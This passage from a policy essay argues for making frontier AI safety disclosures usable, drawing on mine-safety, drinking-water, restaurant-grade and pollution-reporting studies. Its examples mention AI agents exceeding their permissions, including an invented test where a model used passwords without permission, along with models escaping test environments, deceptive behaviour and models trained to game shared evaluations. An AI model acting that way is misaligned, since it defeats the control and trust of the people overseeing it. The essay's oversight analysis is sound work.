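Inspectors of management systems face a similar choice between reading about a system and seeing what it does. Aviation authorities require airlines to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards and dealing with them. An international group of these authorities developed a tool for assessing whether each part of the system is present, suitable for the organization's size and kind, operating, and effective. An airline with a hazard-reporting form has shown only that this part of its system is present.

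The table applies the four questions to one AI safeguard, the isolation of test environments.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Present | A written policy requires staff to isolate tests of dangerous abilities |
| Suitable | The policy covers models that can find and exploit flaws in networks |
| Operating | Logs show that staff checked the isolation before each test and fixed the faults they found |
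| Effective | Skilled attackers, using the company's best model, tried to get out and failed |

Most evidence in published frameworks answers the first question and part of the second. Anthropic's yearly outside check on whether it follows its main procedures extends to the third. Very little public evidence answers the fourth.

American prosecutors ask comparable questions when they decide how to treat a company that may have broken the law. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) directs them to consider whether the company designed its compliance programme well, whether it gave the programme enough money and authority, and whether the programme works in practice. Prosecutors may ask which deals the company stopped or changed because of compliance concerns. It is much harder to answer that question with paperwork than to show that a policy exists.

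A regulator could ask AI companies the same question by asking them to name the last three releases that a safety finding delayed or changed, and to provide the internal records. OpenAI could cite GPT-6.1 Astra as one example.

Effectiveness is easier to judge in aviation, because airlines make millions of flights and record their near misses. AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes, but they do have smaller failures that inspectors could count, such as users getting around filters and agents exceeding their permissions. Inspectors would have to reward companies for finding these failures, because otherwise a company that had stopped looking for them would appear to have the most effective system.

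Another weakness of the prosecutors' questions is that they come after a suspected crime, when the company has a strong incentive to put together a flattering answer. An AI regulator could ask the same questions every year and choose which releases to examine, so the company could not prepare only its best example.

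## Disclosures whose readers can act

Most readers of a safety report cannot inspect the company or demand its records, but they can sell their shares or refuse to buy its products, and a company that expects this has a reason to improve. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, examined eight major disclosure policies to find out when disclosure works this way. They concluded that the information must above all become part of decisions people already make. Readers have to use it in their choices, and the organization has to use their response in its planning.

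### The disclosure cycle

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, divides the process into six steps. Their simplest example is the hygiene grades of A, B or C that Los Angeles County introduced for restaurants to display in their windows. The table follows a restaurant through these steps and gives an example of how each can fail elsewhere.

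| Step | In a restaurant | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires disclosure | The county orders restaurants to display grades | Few people witness a medical error, so a law on reporting errors is hard to enforce |
| The information becomes public | The grade is in the window | Records of disciplinary action against doctors sit in scattered county courthouses |
| Readers notice and understand it | A diner sees a C | Most patients ignore hospital report cards and ask their doctor or friends |
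| Readers act on it | The diner eats elsewhere | A worker learns that a chemical is hazardous but has no other job to go to |
| The organization notices and understands their response | The owner sees takings fall and blames the C | A cereal maker blames a rival's advertising when shoppers actually want less sugar |
| The organization changes | The owner cleans the kitchen | A carmaker needs three or four years to redesign a car that rolls over |

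Readers can also use a disclosure without serving its purpose. Congress required nutrition labels in order to reduce heart disease and other chronic illnesses. A shopper who uses the label to pick cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat has responded to the information without lowering their risk of heart disease.

Fung and colleagues noticed that organizations often act before anyone responds. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the government first published their figures. This helps the public but makes the theory harder to test, because a company that improves when no reader has visibly reacted may have been anticipating a reaction or may have had some other reason.

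### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The best evidence that it matters where a disclosure appears comes from American mines. Since 2000 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) has published each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website. After a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, Congress added a clause on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must now include serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. The American companies among them must also file a notice within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order, one of the most serious findings an inspector can make.

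MSHA usually puts inspection results online within a day, so the law changed where people would come across this information without adding to it. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines belonging to SEC-registered companies with 23,533 whose owners did not have to file. Between 2002 and 2013, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% in the first group relative to the second.

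Citations could have fallen because inspectors became more lenient, knowing that a serious citation would now appear in a financial report. But if inspectors had been downgrading serious violations, minor citations should have risen at these mines, and the researchers found no such rise. Injuries also fell, which suggests that the mines became safer. Mines report their own injuries, so some may have gone unrecorded, though the law did not require financial reports to include injuries other than deaths.

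Public anger after the disaster might also have put more pressure on large, well-known companies than on small private ones. To check, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups responded to it in the same way, which makes this explanation less likely.

Investors had good reason to overlook the MSHA website, which listed mines one at a time, often under the name of a subsidiary. The average company in the study owned about 24 mines, and anyone who wanted its whole record had to work out which ones belonged to it. The financial report combined those records in a document investors already read.

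Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% around the notices of imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially those that advertise socially responsible investment. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, fund ownership fell more than twice as much when a company filed a notice as when the order appeared only on the MSHA website.

Investors may not be responsible for all of the improvement, because senior managers have to certify financial reports and so have to look at the safety record every quarter. The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from that. The improvement also came with a drop in labour productivity of about 0.9%.

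### Water reports delivered to customers

American water suppliers have had to write an annual report for their customers since the late 1990s, listing any contaminants they detected and any standards they violated. How they must deliver it depends on how many people they serve. Suppliers serving up to 500 people only have to provide it on request. Larger ones have to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those serving 10,000 or more have to mail it to customers. Those serving more than 100,000 must also post it online.

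In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used these rules to compare large suppliers, which had to mail the report, with smaller ones, which only had to make it available. The study covered 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. In a later commentary, Bennear and Olmstead reported that mailing reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

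They suspected political pressure. A supplier that mails bad news to every household can expect complaints to the town's politicians. Suppliers had little reason to fear losing sales, because customers can hardly switch to another water supplier and drink so little of the water they buy that switching to bottled water would barely affect sales. Suppliers also knew about their violations without the reports, because they already had to report them to the state.

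A larger study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), weakened both the finding about mail and this explanation. It followed 46,900 suppliers across the country from 1990 to 2001 and matched those above each size limit with similar ones below it. The duty to publish reduced health violations by about 0.04 per supplier per year, or 33%, and the effect lasted through 2001. Mailing had no clear additional effect in the comparison designed to test it, but it had a small one when the researchers analysed all the delivery rules together.

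Baker and colleagues concluded that suppliers responded to having to disclose, rather than to the method of disclosure. Suppliers with richer or more Democratic customers did not respond more strongly than others, although the researchers would have expected them to if political pressure were the cause. The researchers now think it more likely that the duty to disclose led staff to improve how they ran the system.

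That explanation has a weakness. The comparison group, suppliers with 500 or fewer customers, also had to prepare reports, so if preparing a report were enough, both groups should have improved. Very small suppliers may have lacked the staff or money to act on what they learned. It is also possible that a report only works if it reaches people who did not ask for it, and that a newspaper reaches them about as well as the post.

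The 33% national result is also less solid than it appears. When the researchers left out the 4,147 suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and allowed for differences in size, they could no longer detect an effect of publishing. Large suppliers, which had to mail their reports, may therefore account for much of the national effect. Earlier studies had also found suppliers timing or choosing their water samples to avoid recording a violation, and the national data cannot show how much of the improvement came from this.

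### The restaurant grades

The evidence on restaurant grades once looked much stronger than it does now. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied Los Angeles County before and after it introduced grade cards in January 1998. Hygiene scores rose by about 5%. Before the change, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score, but afterwards a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than one with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

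Inspectors might have scored restaurants more leniently once the public could see the results, so Jin and Leslie took the fall in illness as evidence that kitchens were cleaner. Weil and colleagues relied on the study in their account of disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

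Ho and colleagues reproduced the result, then extended the five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer record showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades existed. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling by 1998. They also fell in neighbouring counties. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, they found the same apparent effect of grading, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

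Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a published reply. They confirmed that the fall in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California, but accepted that it was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. A restaurant chain could have cleaned up all its branches in the region, but this cannot explain a decline that began about four years earlier, so the outbreak is the better explanation.

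Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so there is still reason to think that diners used the grades. Without the illness result, though, it is hard to tell whether restaurants cleaned their kitchens in response or inspectors relaxed their standards. Ho's earlier *Fudging the Nudge* covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that Fung, Graham and Weil have directed, reports that he found inflated grades in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

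The window may not be the best place for a grade, since many people choose a restaurant before they leave home. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% at restaurants with low scores, relative to restaurants with higher scores. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one, though that result again depends on inspectors scoring consistently.

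### Reported cuts in pollution

Readers can also act on figures that are wrong. Under American law, industrial plants estimate their own releases of toxic chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the estimates in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported air emissions fell steeply after publication began, and supporters of disclosure often cite the inventory as a success. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with measurements from EPA air monitors and found that these did not always show a similar decline.

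They also used Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many sets of natural measurements. The share of numbers that begin with the digit d is:

share(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers therefore begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Where the monitor readings for a chemical had more low first digits than high ones, de Marchi and Hamilton expected the plants' reports to show the same pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that plants were not giving accurate estimates. Invented or heavily rounded figures could produce such a mismatch.

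Neither test proves that plants lied. An air monitor measures pollution from all sources at one spot, so it may miss a real cut at one factory. Fung and colleagues point out that some plants changed only their estimating methods, which would reduce the reported total without reducing the pollution. King and Lenox's comparison of chemical companies relied on such self-reported emissions, so it has the same uncertainty.

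Errors can also make a plant look worse than it is. ProPublica investigated alarming emissions figures on the EPA's website that had prompted no public outcry or enforcement, and found that they were wrong. If residents or officials had been using the figures, somebody would probably have questioned them sooner.

### Who can use frontier AI reports

Frontier AI reports have several kinds of reader, and the cycle fails at a different step for each. The table lists what each reader could decide.

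| Reader | What the reader gets | A decision it could inform | Does it arrive in time? | Can the reader compare companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or other business customer | System card | Whether to buy the model and what access to give it | By launch at the earliest | Rarely, because each company chooses its own tests |
| Outside researcher | System card | What to test next | Usually | Only where companies ran the same test in the same way |
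| Official at Cal OES | Incident report | Whether to warn other agencies or companies | Only if the company recognizes the incident and reports it quickly | Only if reports describe incidents in the same terms |
| Cleared staff at Cal OES | Summary of risks from internal use | The law specifies none | Possibly months after the use began | Doubtful, because companies can set their own schedules |
| EU AI Office | Report on a model's risks | Whether to question the company before the model goes on sale | Yes, if the Office can read it quickly | Partly, because each company defines its own risk tiers |

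A business customer has little reason of its own to act on the gravest dangers. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a C hygiene grade protects their own health. But a hospital that rejects a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon gains almost nothing, since the weapon would endanger its patients whichever model it bought. The hospital has much more reason to care whether an AI agent will exceed its permissions, because that could happen in the hospital's own systems.

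Someone else therefore has to act on dangers that fall mainly on the public. Investors might, since they reacted to disclosures under the mine-safety law even though the people at risk were miners. A similar rule could require publicly traded AI developers to state in every quarterly report which models had crossed a capability threshold, which serious incidents had occurred, and what the company did next. The mine-safety law has no exception for facts too small to affect an investor's decision. An AI rule would also need to omit this exception, because companies could use it to dismiss almost any near miss as financially unimportant.

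A similar disclosure rule would probably work less well for AI than for mines. Government inspectors write the citations for mines, visiting each surface mine at least twice a year and each underground mine at least four times. AI companies would report their own findings, as factories do for the Toxics Release Inventory. The rule would also miss developers that are not publicly traded. Even so, it would put safety findings in front of directors and financial analysts who may never read a system card.

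Officials can act directly for the public, but they need a way to sort the information they receive. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues listed how to triage incident information among the choices California still had to make in carrying out SB 53. They also said the state would need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of their writing group has since moved to Cal OES, which may help the office follow their report's advice.

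That official can start by asking whether other organizations are currently exposed to the same weakness. If a model escaped through a flaw in widely used software, the official could warn other developers the same day. A report that a model behaved deceptively in one company's private system may be just as serious but leave more time for careful review. To decide how quickly to act, the official needs to know which software or safeguard failed, whether the company has stopped the model, and whom it has told. A long account of the company's safety philosophy would slow that decision.

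A legislature could also require the staff who read the summaries of internal use to make a decision about each one. For example, they could have two weeks to decide whether to close the matter, question the company, or refer it for an outside test. If the company had to answer any questions by a set date, it would also know that somebody had read the summary.

The EU AI Office has the best timing of the readers in the table, but it loses that advantage if the company files a few days before launch and the Office takes two months to read the report. A minimum gap between filing and launch would help, with a shorter gap for minor updates so that companies would not have to delay urgent fixes.

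Officials could also compare companies more easily if every report began with the same few numbers, such as how often a model broke out of a standard test environment. A customer could read a single letter grade even faster, but Fung and colleagues warn that grades trade accuracy for simplicity and replace the reader's judgement with an expert's. Experts still disagree about how dangerous AI models are, so publishing the numbers and letting different readers weigh them is safer for now.

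### Rewriting a vague disclosure

Suppose the head of information security at a hospital is deciding whether AI agents may write appointment letters, which would require access to patient records. The developer's system card contains this invented passage:

> We evaluated the model for unauthorized actions in agentic tasks and implemented appropriate mitigations. We assess the remaining risk as low.

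She cannot do anything with this. It does not say what the model did, what the company counts as low, or whether the hospital has to switch on the mitigations itself. The company could have written this instead:

> We gave the model 400 simulated office tasks. In 12 of them (3%), it used a password without permission. Our previous model did this in 5 of the same tasks, and before testing we had set a limit of 8. We now block access to stored passwords by default. With the block on, the model used a password without permission in 1 of the 400 tasks. Administrators who remove the block should have a person approve every login. We have not tested the model on medical records systems.

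If the hospital expects 1,000 tasks a day, the first rate would mean about 30 unauthorized logins a day and the second would mean two or three. One event in 400 is too few for a precise estimate, so the true rate with the block on could easily be several times higher. She might decide to keep the block on and give the agents only a copy of the appointments calendar, without medical histories. She could also make the purchase conditional on a test with medical records software.

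The passage is not ceremonial, because the opposite finding would have changed her decision. If the model had never misused a password in 400 tasks without the block, she might have given it more access, perhaps too much. The vague version could have appeared unchanged after either result, so it would not have helped her decide.

The rewritten passage tells an attacker little, since an attacker would already expect stored passwords to be worth stealing. But it exposes the company to an awkward comparison with its previous model, so its lawyers might prefer the vague version. Customers can counter this by refusing to consider models without such a passage. A group of hospitals would have more influence than one hospital, and could ask every developer to run the same tasks.

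Shared tasks would tempt a company to train its model to pass them without improving the model's behavior elsewhere. The hospitals could reduce this temptation by keeping some tasks secret and replacing them regularly.

The company also has to learn why a customer refused or limited a model. If the hospital limits its order because of the password result and a salesperson records the reason as "price", the safety team will never hear about it, and the company may cut its price instead of fixing the model. The company could avoid this by asking customers for any safety reasons behind their decision and sending the answers to the people who design the safeguards.

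After the agents start work, the hospital can check the company's figure against its own login records. At 1,000 tasks a day, the published rate with the block on implies about 75 unauthorized logins in a 30-day month. If the hospital finds 600 in its records, either the company's test did not represent the hospital's work or the block is not working there. The hospital can withdraw the agents' access that day and send the company an independent count.
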